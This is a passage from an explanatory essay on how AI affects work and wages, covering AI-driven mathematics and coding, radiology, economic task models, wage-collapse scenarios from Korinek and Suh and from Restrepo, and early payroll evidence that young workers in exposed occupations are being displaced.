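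Early-career mathematicians, who have the most at stake, are less confident. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before 6 October, so they had not seen OpenAI's mass release or the Riemann proof. They were reporting expectations, and people worried about AI may be more likely to fill in a survey about it. Even so, if many of them do leave, the field will lose some of the people Tao is counting on to digest the new proofs.

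Prizes face the same uncertainty. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2000, and had not decided by early December whether Alpöge should get it. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era", as Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

### Programming and AI research

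Many software engineers have already moved from writing code to directing AI and checking its work. At Anthropic, Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

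These figures show how much the work has changed, but they are poor measures of how much the engineers still matter. If Claude wrote 95% of the code while the total per engineer grew 45-fold, the engineers would still be writing more than twice as much code themselves as in 2024. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. Alpöge's original proof was over 200 times as long as the shortest version that Sernau's group produced five days later, though both prove the same theorems.

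Checking is also harder in software than in mathematics. Lean can certify a proof because the theorem specifies exactly what the proof has to establish, but most programs have no complete specification. Tests can show that an online shop charges the right price in a thousand cases, but somebody has to decide what should happen when a customer returns half of an order bought with a voucher. As long as customers and managers leave such things unstated, engineers have to find out what they want, much as a machine does in an assistance game. But Anthropic's staff cannot read everything their agents write, so they already approve a lot of code they understand only in outline.

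Many researchers have expected that people would still choose what to try next. AI researchers call this skill research taste. An experiment on a large model can be expensive, so a researcher who picks the right ones makes more progress with the same computers.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain, but only a very large error could account for a rise of that size.

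*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the choice of experiments more directly, using eight open-ended AI research tasks and 24 experts. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with the computing power it used for experiments as the best expert attempt on each task, so it would need about 43 hours on a machine where the expert needed 100.

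That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, it would reach about nine times the best expert's within six months, though eight tasks are a small basis for a forecast. *TasteVal* is still strong evidence against the idea that people will stay better than AI at choosing experiments. Its main limitation is that people set the tasks. A model may be excellent at choosing an experiment to answer a question but much worse at judging whether the question is worth answering. Whatever the model's skill, companies also have a reason to keep making that judgment themselves, because it determines what they spend money on.

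### Why radiologists still have jobs

Radiology is the usual example of a field that survived a forecast of its end. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and compared the profession to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. He was right to expect rapid progress in reading images but wrong about what would follow from it. An American doctor trains for about five years after medical school to become a radiologist, so if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice at once, the supply of new radiologists would have stopped around 2021, when no machine was ready to replace them.

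Some reasons people give for radiologists' survival are likely to last longer than others. Programs that do worse on scans from another hospital can improve with more varied training data. Growing demand for scans has kept radiologists busy, but it wouldn't help them if machines could read the extra scans alone. Other doctors will probably still want radiologists' advice about which scan to order and how to handle a puzzling result, at least until AI gives better advice and they trust it.

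Radiologists also keep their jobs partly because Medicare and Medicaid payment rules make American hospitals use them even for scans that an AI might read better alone. The number of jobs therefore doesn't measure how much radiologists add to accuracy. The rules may be wise, since they leave somebody responsible for mistakes, but regulators can change them even while the rest of the radiologist's job remains. In Europe, Vara's program already has clearance to report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist, though the others still go to one.

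Hinton expected machines to replace people too soon, while Tao, a decade later, thought AI could not make progress on a problem that Claude helped solve within about five weeks. Hinton wrongly inferred the fate of a job from progress on one task, whereas Tao misjudged the task itself. A student choosing a profession needs to know both what AI will be able to do and whether anyone will still pay a person to do it, and experts have been badly wrong about each.

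## How does automation change the demand for human work?

Automation reduces the demand for people in the tasks machines take over, but it can increase demand for them in other tasks. *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016) sets out a task model that economists often use to study this balance. In the model, making anything requires many tasks. A furniture company has to design a chair, cut the wood and find a customer, and for each task it uses either people or capital, which includes machines and software.

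Automation leaves people with a smaller share of the tasks, which lowers wages. It also makes production cheaper, so the economy produces more and needs more of the tasks that people still do, which raises wages. In the simplest version of the model, every task receives an equal and fixed share of total spending, so

average wage = labour's share of tasks × output per worker.

Suppose output is £100,000 per worker and people do 60% of the tasks, so the average wage is £60,000. If machines reduce people's share to 50%, the average wage rises only if output per worker grows by more than 20%, to above £120,000. If output grows by 10%, the country is richer but the average wage falls to £55,000. New tasks for people can make up the difference. If they bring people's share back to 55%, growth of about 9% is enough to keep the average wage at £60,000, and growth of 10% raises it to £60,500.

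A mediocre machine can be worse for workers than an excellent one, because both displace the same people but a machine that is barely cheaper than a worker adds hardly anything to output. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows that this happens at first whenever machines improve gradually. A firm replaces a worker as soon as a machine can do the task for the same cost, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gains come later, as machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate from American data that machines' productivity at a task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Workers can therefore lose a task years before most of the benefit arrives. If an AI system were far cheaper than workers from the day it went on sale, output would jump at once.

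### New tasks

New tasks always raise labour's share in this model, but that is nearly true by definition, because the model counts only new tasks at which people have the advantage. Data are needed to show whether an economy creates enough of them. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) used industry records to explain why employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades. Even before today's chatbots existed, displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while the creation of new tasks and the growth of productivity had both slowed.

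AI may make it harder for new tasks to make up for the work that people lose to automation. When offices bought computers, they needed people to repair them, because the computers couldn't repair themselves. Companies that use AI agents need people to monitor them, but at Anthropic, software already does part of the monitoring. If AI can learn new tasks about as fast as companies invent them, those tasks won't restore labour's share of income for long.

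### Why the slowest task matters

Suppose a consultant spends eight hours researching and writing a report and two hours talking to the client. If a machine does the research and writing instantly, talking to clients goes from a fifth of her work to all of it, and she can produce five reports in the ten hours she used to need for one. She can't produce more than five in that time, however good the machine becomes, unless the conversations also get shorter.

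Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such bottlenecks "weak links". A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because she still has to decide what to calculate. With Tonetti, he works out how much national output (GDP) would grow if some tasks became free and unlimited. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

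(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. The formula applies when σ is below 1, which means every task is essential. If σ is 0.5, making 80% of the economy's tasks free multiplies output by five. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, output only doubles.

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would add about 2% to output when σ is 0.5, and less than 1% when it is 0.3. If cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, makes up about a third of GDP, making all of it free would add about 19% when σ is 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites this kind of result as a reason to expect AI to have only modest effects on growth over that period.

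Past automation supports the idea of weak links. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In the simplest task model, labour's share of income would have fallen from 67% to 19%. It actually fell from 65% to 58%, because the tasks left to people became more valuable as machines made the others cheap. The task estimate is rough, since they got it from ChatGPT's research tool, but it would have to be far off to change the conclusion.

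### When does a bottleneck protect workers?

A bottleneck protects the people who work in it only if others can't move into the same work. The estimate that free cognitive work would add 19% to GDP assumes that the displaced workers produce nothing else. The table uses the same production function to show what would happen if they moved into the remaining jobs, assuming that half of all workers do cognitive work and that everyone is equally good at those jobs.

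| After machines take over all cognitive work | GDP | Pay in the remaining jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers stay idle | Up 19% | Up 78% |
| They all move to the remaining jobs | Up 48% | Down 63% |
| They all move, and other capital doubles | Up 138% | Up 78% |

In the second case, twice as many people are building houses and caring for patients with the same number of cranes and hospital beds, so an extra worker adds little. In the third case, investment catches up and everyone who works is better off than before. A plumber's prospects therefore depend on how many former accountants retrain as plumbers, and how quickly, as well as on what robots can do.

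Workers at a bottleneck also risk being replaced by robots, because their high pay gives companies a reason to automate their work. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines get better at a task as they gather data on it, and firms put extra capital into tasks with little data. Every task is eventually automated in this model, even though all of them are essential. This result assumes that, with enough data, a machine can reach any level of productivity at any task. Jones and Tonetti leave open whether that is true. They suggest that for at least several decades people will probably still help patients with dementia through a confused night, rewire old buildings and run kindergartens.

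In one economic model, labour's share of income would eventually fall to zero if machines could do every task, but rise towards 100% if 3% of tasks always needed a person, because everything else would become almost free. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth would look the same in both cases for about 75 years. If machines across the whole economy improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth would pass 6% a year by 2030 and the two cases would diverge within decades. Recent progress in AI suggests that the slower simulation underestimates the pace of automation for cognitive work, though not necessarily for physical work such as wiring.

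AT&T's telephone operators show how long a bottleneck can last. They connected calls by hand and once made up more than half of the company's workforce. Inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T did not begin adopting it until the late 1910s, and the process took decades. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) attribute much of the delay to the operators' links with nearly every other part of the business, which also had to change when switching was automated. These links protected operators for decades, a large part of a working life, but AT&T eventually automated the work.

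Workers' protection from automation can also end suddenly. Gans and Goldfarb find that when the quality of one task affects the value of the others, a firm may gain only by automating several tasks together, even if machines improve gradually. In an invented example, a worker earns £30,000 and does two tasks, each at a quality of 0.8. Perfect work would be worth £100,000. A machine can do either task at a quality of 0.75 for £5,000, and if it does one, the worker has time to do the other at 0.9.

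| Tasks automated | Overall quality | Value of work | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | £64,000 | £30,000 | £34,000 |
| One | 0.675 | £67,500 | £35,000 | £32,500 |
| Both | 0.5625 | £56,250 | £10,000 | £46,250 |

In one example, a worker's job consists of two tasks. Automating one improves the work but lowers profit, because the firm still has to pay her full salary. Automating both makes the work worse but raises profit, so the firm goes directly from automating nothing to replacing her. A year earlier, when the machines were still slightly too poor or too expensive to replace her, her job would have looked unaffected by AI.

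A worker can also lose a task that she does better than the machine. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* shows that this can happen when AI handles the steps before and after it. Her extra skill may not make up for the added effort of handing the work to her and back.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Workers are less likely to crowd into a bottleneck and push down pay if the remaining work takes years to learn. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that automation's effect on an occupation depends on whether it removes easy or hard tasks. Automating the easy tasks leaves work that fewer people are qualified to do, so pay rises and employment falls. If machines take the hard tasks, more people can do the job, so employment rises and pay falls, much as happened to taxi drivers after navigation software arrived.

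Their main example compares two kinds of American clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks no longer did basic bookkeeping but still handled problems that require training. Between 1980 and 2018, their numbers fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Stock and inventory clerks lost the harder parts of their job, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and shelving. Over the same period, their numbers rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. A measure of exposure that counted only routine tasks would have predicted similar outcomes for both groups.

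To test this more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of tasks from 1977 and 2018 across 303 occupations. They rated a task as more expert if its description used specialist words that are rare in ordinary English. Occupations that lost their less expert tasks tended to gain pay and lose workers relative to the rest of the economy, and those that lost their expert tasks did the opposite. The number of tasks had a separate association with employment, as occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink, though their pay did not fall.

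Job advertisements show a similar pattern in the tasks that remain after automation. *The Remainder Effect* (Bessen, Denk and Meng, 2022) reports that employers ask for more detailed skills after they automate. Automation also affects workers in the same occupation differently, because they may be good at different parts of the job. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models these differences and finds large gains for some workers and large losses for others, even without counting lost jobs.

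AI seems more likely than earlier software to automate the hard tasks in a job. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate expensive human work first, partly because work people find difficult, such as advanced mathematics, is often easier for machines than walking or handling objects. If that pattern also holds within occupations, many professionals will resemble the inventory clerks more than the accounting clerks. But a job whose hardest part is persuading a nervous client or taking the blame for a decision could still become better paid.

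### What happens when a service becomes cheaper

Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible reason why accounting clerks became scarcer. Computers made each clerk more productive, and companies may not have wanted much more bookkeeping. Employment depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage increase in the amount people buy when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose AI lets each lawyer draw up twice as many contracts, and the price of a contract halves.

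| Price elasticity | Contracts sold | Lawyers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 41% | Down 29% |
| 1 | Doubles | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Up 183% | Up 41% |

An elasticity above 1 is enough to increase employment here only because the lawyers' time is the whole cost. If their time were half the cost, doubling their productivity would reduce the price by only a quarter. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, the firm would need 23% fewer lawyers, and employment would grow only if the elasticity exceeded about 2.4. If the firm keeps the savings as profit instead of cutting its price, customers have no reason to buy more.

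Demand for a product also weakens as people get enough of it. A family that could afford only one shirt per person may buy several each when shirts become cheap, but each additional shirt is less useful. Food is the clearest case, because people can eat only so much, so better farm machinery reduced the number of farmers. As food became cheaper, families spent more on other things, which created work elsewhere. A country can therefore keep its total employment while an occupation nearly disappears, though the new jobs may not help a 55-year-old farmer who loses his work.

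### Can tasks disappear without jobs disappearing?

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) argues that forecasters are too quick to infer what employers will do from what AI can do. It draws on *Messy Jobs* (2026), a book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, and examines whether employers can separate the tasks AI does from the rest of a job.

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) distinguishes jobs by how costly it is to separate their tasks. If separation is cheap, AI takes over some of the tasks and the job becomes narrower. Whether this reduces the demand for workers depends on how customers respond to the lower price. If separation is expensive, AI improves the worker's performance, but she stays in the job and keeps a share of what it earns.

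Automating part of a job can make the rest take longer. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who spends half her time writing code and half finding errors in it. Writing the code helps her understand it. If AI writes it instead and the errors take her twice as long to find, automating half of her job saves no time. This protects her job only until AI can find the errors too, and AI is getting better at both tasks.

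The Booth article also recalls earlier predictions that failed. In 1589 Queen Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine because she feared it would make her subjects beggars. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Simon's error is weak evidence for the article's argument, because he was wrong about what machines could do. Radiology is better evidence, since AI did learn to read scans and hospitals still have too few radiologists, but the telephone operators are evidence against the argument.

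*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that when firms rearrange tasks around AI, keeping a senior job intact can eliminate the less expert job beneath it. For example, a law firm might keep every partner because clients want one person to understand the whole case, and have the partners use AI for the research that junior lawyers used to do. The occupation would still exist, and its remaining members might earn more than before, but law graduates would have no junior jobs to start in.

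## What would people earn if machines could do every task?

In 1901 about 3.25 million horses worked in England, more than ever before. They had lost long-distance haulage to the railways and much factory work to steam, but people still used them to plough fields, pull carts and work down mines. The petrol engine could do those jobs too, and by 1924 fewer than two million working horses remained. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, just as farm horses had lost theirs to tractors.

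Steckel and White (2012), in *Engines of Growth*, estimate that farm machinery raised American GDP by more than 8%. That growth didn't help the horses, even though there was always something left for them to pull. An American farm horse ate the crop from about three acres a year, so its work had to be worth at least that much to the farmer. Farmers had no reason to keep a horse once a tractor could do the work for less.

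People have several advantages over horses. They can change jobs, and White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* reports that the tractor released millions of workers for factories and services. That advantage would shrink if machines could do the other jobs too. People can also own machines, so a family with enough shares could get richer while its wages fell, though many families own few or none. And people can vote to tax the owners, as long as they keep political influence.

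Unlike horses, people also buy things, and they may prefer a human to a machine for some jobs, such as nursing. Those preferences matter more than the amount workers spend, because the owners of the machines could spend the income themselves, on houses, space travel or more machines. Companies could therefore replace their workers without running out of customers, though some conclude otherwise.

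### Why there could still be work

People could still find work even if machines were better at every task, because of comparative advantage, an idea from David Ricardo's nineteenth-century theory of trade.

| | Reports per hour | Rooms cleaned per hour | Reports given up to clean one room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The machine writes ten times as fast as the person and cleans twice as fast. An hour of her cleaning frees the machine for half an hour, long enough to write five more reports, while an hour of her writing adds only one. The machine's owner therefore gains by paying her to clean. This works only if machine time is scarce. If the owner could switch on another machine at no cost, he would gain nothing by paying her.

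The same example limits her pay. An hour of her cleaning replaces half an hour of machine time, so if a machine rents for $60 an hour, nobody will pay her more than $30. If the rent falls to $2, the most she can earn is $1. In general,

hourly wage ≤ machine hours that would replace an hour of her work × price of a machine hour.

At a dollar an hour, she would earn $10 for a ten-hour day. Ricardo's theory doesn't guarantee that this will pay for food and a room. Horses also had a comparative advantage in some work in 1924, but that didn't guarantee that their work would cover the cost of keeping them.

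A low wage in dollars need not mean poverty, because cheap machines would also make many goods cheap. Clothes and medical advice might cost pennies. Rent is less likely to fall as far, since machines can't make more land in the middle of a city. Economists have to model the whole economy to work out what a wage would buy.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do harder tasks each year, and once they can do a task, a unit of machinery does it exactly as well as a worker. Production needs every task, and extra work on one is a poor substitute for missing work on another.

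They simulate four futures, which differ in how fast machines advance and whether some tasks always stay out of reach.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | They take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | Grow by about 2% a year, like output |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
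| Aggressive AGI | Everything within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks very soon, but never all of them | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

The 20-year and five-year figures come from an estimate Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts. In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. With the parameters Korinek and Suh chose, the final wage is a little over a third of its starting level.

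Wages can collapse even while some tasks still require people. In one calculation, for an economy with ten units of machinery per worker, the wage rises almost sevenfold by the time machines can do 83% of tasks, then loses about 85% of its value before they can do 91%. Wages rise at first because machines take over some tasks and let people concentrate on the rest. When machines can do 91% of tasks, only people can do the other 9%, but workers also make up 9% (one in eleven) of the economy's combined stock of workers and machines. That is enough workers to do those tasks as thoroughly as machines do the others, so employers no longer have to pay extra for a person.

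If the economy had 99 units of machinery per worker, this point would come at 99% instead of 91%. Wages therefore depend on whether investment in machinery keeps up with automation. With the parameters from the simulations, wages grow fastest in the long run if machines take on 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18%, wages collapse and then stop growing, even though there are always some tasks that only people can do.

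Korinek and Suh also give a reason to doubt that new jobs would help. They point out that "prompt engineering", the job of writing instructions for AI, combines old abilities such as defining a goal, reading a result and deciding whether to try again. A machine with all the component abilities could do a new job as soon as somebody invents it. It is less certain that machines will ever have all of them. The argument that they will is that a human brain can do only a finite amount of computing, so there must be a hardest task that people can perform.

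In the model, wages could rise again after the collapse if machines also automate research. By that point a worker earns as much as a unit of machinery earns its owner, and better technology raises that amount. Wages would still be a shrinking share of output.

### How wages can hold up while labour's share disappears

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reaches a less gloomy conclusion about wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that a finite amount of computing could do any kind of work, and that the world's computing power will grow without limit. He then asks which work must expand for the economy to keep growing. Energy production probably must, but crafts and hospitality may not have to. He calls work that doesn't have to expand supplementary.

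Machines eventually take on all the essential work in this model, although Ricardo's theory might seem to suggest that people would specialise in part of it. If people alone did some essential task, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and it would hold the economy back. Machines therefore join in, even where people carry on doing the same work. When all work is essential, output becomes

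output = A × (computing power + computing that would replace all human work),

where A is the output from one more unit of computing. A worker earns A times the computing it would take to replace her at whatever work she can do that needs the most computing. The wage ceiling from the cleaning example has become the wage itself.

Suppose that A is 1 and that replacing everybody's work would take 100 units of computing.

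| Computing power | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Wages stay the same because computing always has another productive use, so replacing the workers would mean taking 100 units away from something else, however many units there are. Labour's share of income tends to zero because output grows while wages do not. With 900 units of computing, dividing all income equally would give each person ten times the average wage, so ownership would matter far more than pay. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the income from it.

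The effect of better software on wages depends on whether it improves every task or only some. If engineers halved the computing needed for every task, each unit of computing would produce twice as much and wages would not change. If they halved it only for translation, translators' pay would fall by nearly half.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could form their own economy without AGI, produce as much as before, and be better off. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Real workers who broke away would also need farmland, buildings and vehicles, and would have to outbid the owners of the machines for them.

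This largely explains why Korinek and Suh find that wages fall. In their model, workers start with plenty of equipment, which makes labor scarce and valuable. After the collapse, workers earn only what they could have produced with no equipment. Workers in Restrepo's model start with no equipment, so they have no such advantage to lose. Since most workers today depend on equipment and buildings that somebody else owns, his guarantee is weaker than it sounds. He accepts that it can fail if other resources are scarce, but expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

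Even where the guarantee holds, it covers workers' total earnings, not each person's. If computing power is the main constraint, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If the software is the constraint, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when engineers automate the last task that only people with her skills could do. Until then she may earn a large premium, which makes the drop hard to foresee.

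Restrepo says most human work may not be automated because it isn't important enough, though Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction rather than a possibility. In Restrepo's model, firms leave such work to people because so many are available that their wages are too low to make replacing them worthwhile.

### Limits on chips, energy and robots

A shortage of chips would help workers. If it doubled the price of machine time, it would also double the most an employer would pay a person to do the same work. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. However, the estimate for computers dates from 2023, and a machine doesn't have to copy a brain to do its work. Korinek and Suh note that a basic computer needs one operation for a sum that probably takes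 a brain the equivalent of billions. They also expect chip shortages to pass, because companies can build more factories.

Shortages of land, minerals or energy would be worse for workers, because nobody can manufacture more of these resources. Korinek and Suh add such a resource, which receives 10% of all income, to their business-as-usual scenario. Wages then peak after about ten years, and after 25 years workers are no longer scarce. Each new machine adds less to output because it shares the same minerals or energy, so investment slows and automation outpaces it. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by Korinek, compares this with most of history, when land was scarce and people were plentiful.

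In 1915 the United States used about 93 million acres to feed its horses and mules. As tractors replaced the animals, farmers turned that land over to growing food and fibre for people. People could lose resources in a similar way. If land and electricity became the scarcest resources, households would have to bid for them against the owners of data centres while earning less from their work.

Machines will probably take longer to master all physical work, but a wage ceiling applies there too. Suppose a robot plumber costs $40,000 and lasts 20,000 working hours, which is $2 an hour, and that electricity, repairs and computing add another $1 an hour. If the robot works as well and as quickly as a human plumber, the human can't charge more than $3 an hour to customers who have no preference between them. The ceiling is far higher today because no such robot is for sale.

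### Laws that require a person

A law can reserve a job for people no matter how little a machine costs, as American payment rules do for the final reading of many medical scans. Korinek and Suh call work that society reserves for people after machines can do it "nostalgic jobs", and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines could do every task.

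One simulation estimates how much output a country would lose if its government slowed automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the baseline AGI scenario, the government has no reason to act until year 14. From then on, it slows automation, and wages keep rising instead of collapsing. The loss is small at first, but eventually the country gives up nearly all of the output it could have had. Reserving only the courts for human workers would sacrifice far less output, but it would also employ few people.

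Such laws may also become hard to defend. Korinek and Suh point out that if AI judges were clearly fairer and more consistent than human ones, it might seem wrong to leave people's liberty subject to human error. Defenders of human judges would then need a reason other than accuracy, such as a right to be judged only by other people.

### Would customers pay for a person?

Restrepo doubts that the "human touch" will protect much work. He asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew its patient perfectly, never tired and was available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. In his model, a machine can make up for that lack by using more computing power.

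This argument is persuasive when a customer wants a result, such as a cure, but much less so when she wants a person, such as an old friend or a human contestant in a title match. No amount of computing can replace that person, so the wage ceiling disappears for such work. Pay could then rise as customers grew richer, which Restrepo's assumptions rule out.

People's spending is some evidence of such a preference. Human chess champions still play for large prizes, although a free app would beat them. People buy concert tickets, although they could hear a flawless recording at home. Horses kept some work in racing and riding because customers wanted a horse and not just transport. But most people readily use cash machines and book their own flights online. They seem to pay extra when the person is part of what they are buying, and to care much less when the person is only a means of providing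 it.

These examples don't show that such work could support everyone. Spectators mostly want to watch the best, so a few performers can serve an enormous audience. Care, teaching and hospitality could employ many more people, because a nurse can hold only one patient's hand at a time. But machines do not yet provide most of these services better and more cheaply than people, and how many customers would stay with people once they did is uncertain. Korinek and Suh also mention that robots might eventually pass for human. A business that charged extra for real people would then need a way to prove that it employed them.

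The size of the sector matters less than its size multiplied by that of the economy. If the workers' time is the whole cost of the service,

total pay = share of spending on human services × output.

Suppose output today is 100 and workers receive 60 of it. If human services were the only work left and output stayed the same, customers would have to spend 60% of their money on those services to keep total pay at 60. If output tripled, 20% would be enough, and if it grew twelvefold, 5% would be. A small sector in a very rich economy could therefore support wages as high as today's if the owners of the machines wanted to spend that much on other people's company and care.

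History gives some reason for hope about that share. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, 80% to 90% of American workers farmed in the eighteenth century. Food later became cheap, and people spent more of their money on other things. If machine-made goods became cheap too, customers might spend most of their income on whatever only people could provide, but they might also spend it on land, energy or better machines.

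Even with generous total spending, much of the work might pay badly. Gardels reports in *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’* that Autor expects low pay for care-home orderlies, child-care providers and food service workers. Nearly anyone can learn these jobs, and in a fully automated economy nearly everyone might be looking for one.

### Where economists disagree

On 28 June 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* published a debate between Korinek, Autor and Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab. Autor argued that technology automates and complements what people do, but also creates new expertise and new work. MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* quotes him as doubting that "human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how" will lose their economic value. At a *New York Times* round table earlier in the year, he pointed out that cars, aircraft and telecommunications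 had all created industries that nobody had worked in before.

According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2026) summary of the round table, Korinek replied that past technologies raised employment and wages but AI may not. Labour had been the economy's scarcest factor for centuries, he said, and AGI could end that. But if AI advanced only modestly, he thought the pattern of the Industrial Revolution might repeat, with disruption followed by adaptation. Autor doesn't rule out the extreme case. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) consider futures that range from gradual automation to human labour becoming completely obsolete.

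So the two disagree more about whether machines that can do everything are coming than about what would follow if they came. A 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, divides the wider debate similarly, into when AI will reliably complete many work tasks and how strongly and quickly new jobs will appear.

Autor's historical examples are weak evidence about machines that can learn new jobs themselves. The number of working horses in England also peaked long after the Industrial Revolution began, only a few years before it declined. Autor's list of human strengths also groups know-how and judgement, which are worth less if a machine has more of them, with empathy, which may keep its value because a patient wants it from somebody who can feel it. Korinek's side of the argument has a gap too, because customers may not want machines to do every task that machines can do.

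Gimbel is more concerned with the next few years. In the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, she says the pressing question about a technological shock is "how painful is it going to be?" Economists disagree about that too. The *Journal* also asked a panel of 16 for forecasts, and all of them expected AI to raise productivity. Chandar reports in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that five predicted a net loss of jobs, eight no change and two a net gain. Restrepo was among the five who predicted a loss, despite his proof about total wages.

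Even if the optimists are right, workers may suffer for decades first, as they did in the Industrial Revolution. Natasha Sarin, a Yale economist at the *Times* round table, said that weavers' real wages more than halved in the first two decades of the 1800s. Autor added that working-class living standards took roughly five decades to start rising.

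## How many workers has AI displaced so far?

By late 2026 AI had not put enough people out of work to show up in total American employment, but it had probably made it harder for young people to start in some occupations. The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses a sample of ADP's records up to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 onwards.

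To measure exposure, the researchers used GPT-4's ratings of how much a language model could speed up each task in an official list of the work done in every occupation. They ranked the occupations by exposure and divided them into five groups. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, while home health aides are among the least exposed. They then followed employment in each group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

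They found no sign of economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4%. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups, up from 15% in data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

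### What the 19% does and doesn't measure

The 19% is a relative gap, not a count of lost jobs. In the example, the gap of 210 workers consists of 110 jobs that existed in 2022 and were lost, and 100 that would have been added if employment had grown as it did elsewhere.

A relative gap can also count the same person twice. Suppose two groups of occupations, one more exposed to AI than the other, each employ 1,000 young people, and 50 who would have become programmers go into home care instead. The exposed group falls to 950 and the other rises to 1,050, which leaves the exposed group 9.5% behind even though everyone has a job. Something like this may have happened at the ADP firms, where total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%.

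Young workers in the exposed occupations were also a small group, about 4% of the sample in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, that would be less than 1% of the sample's jobs, which is why the total hardly moved.

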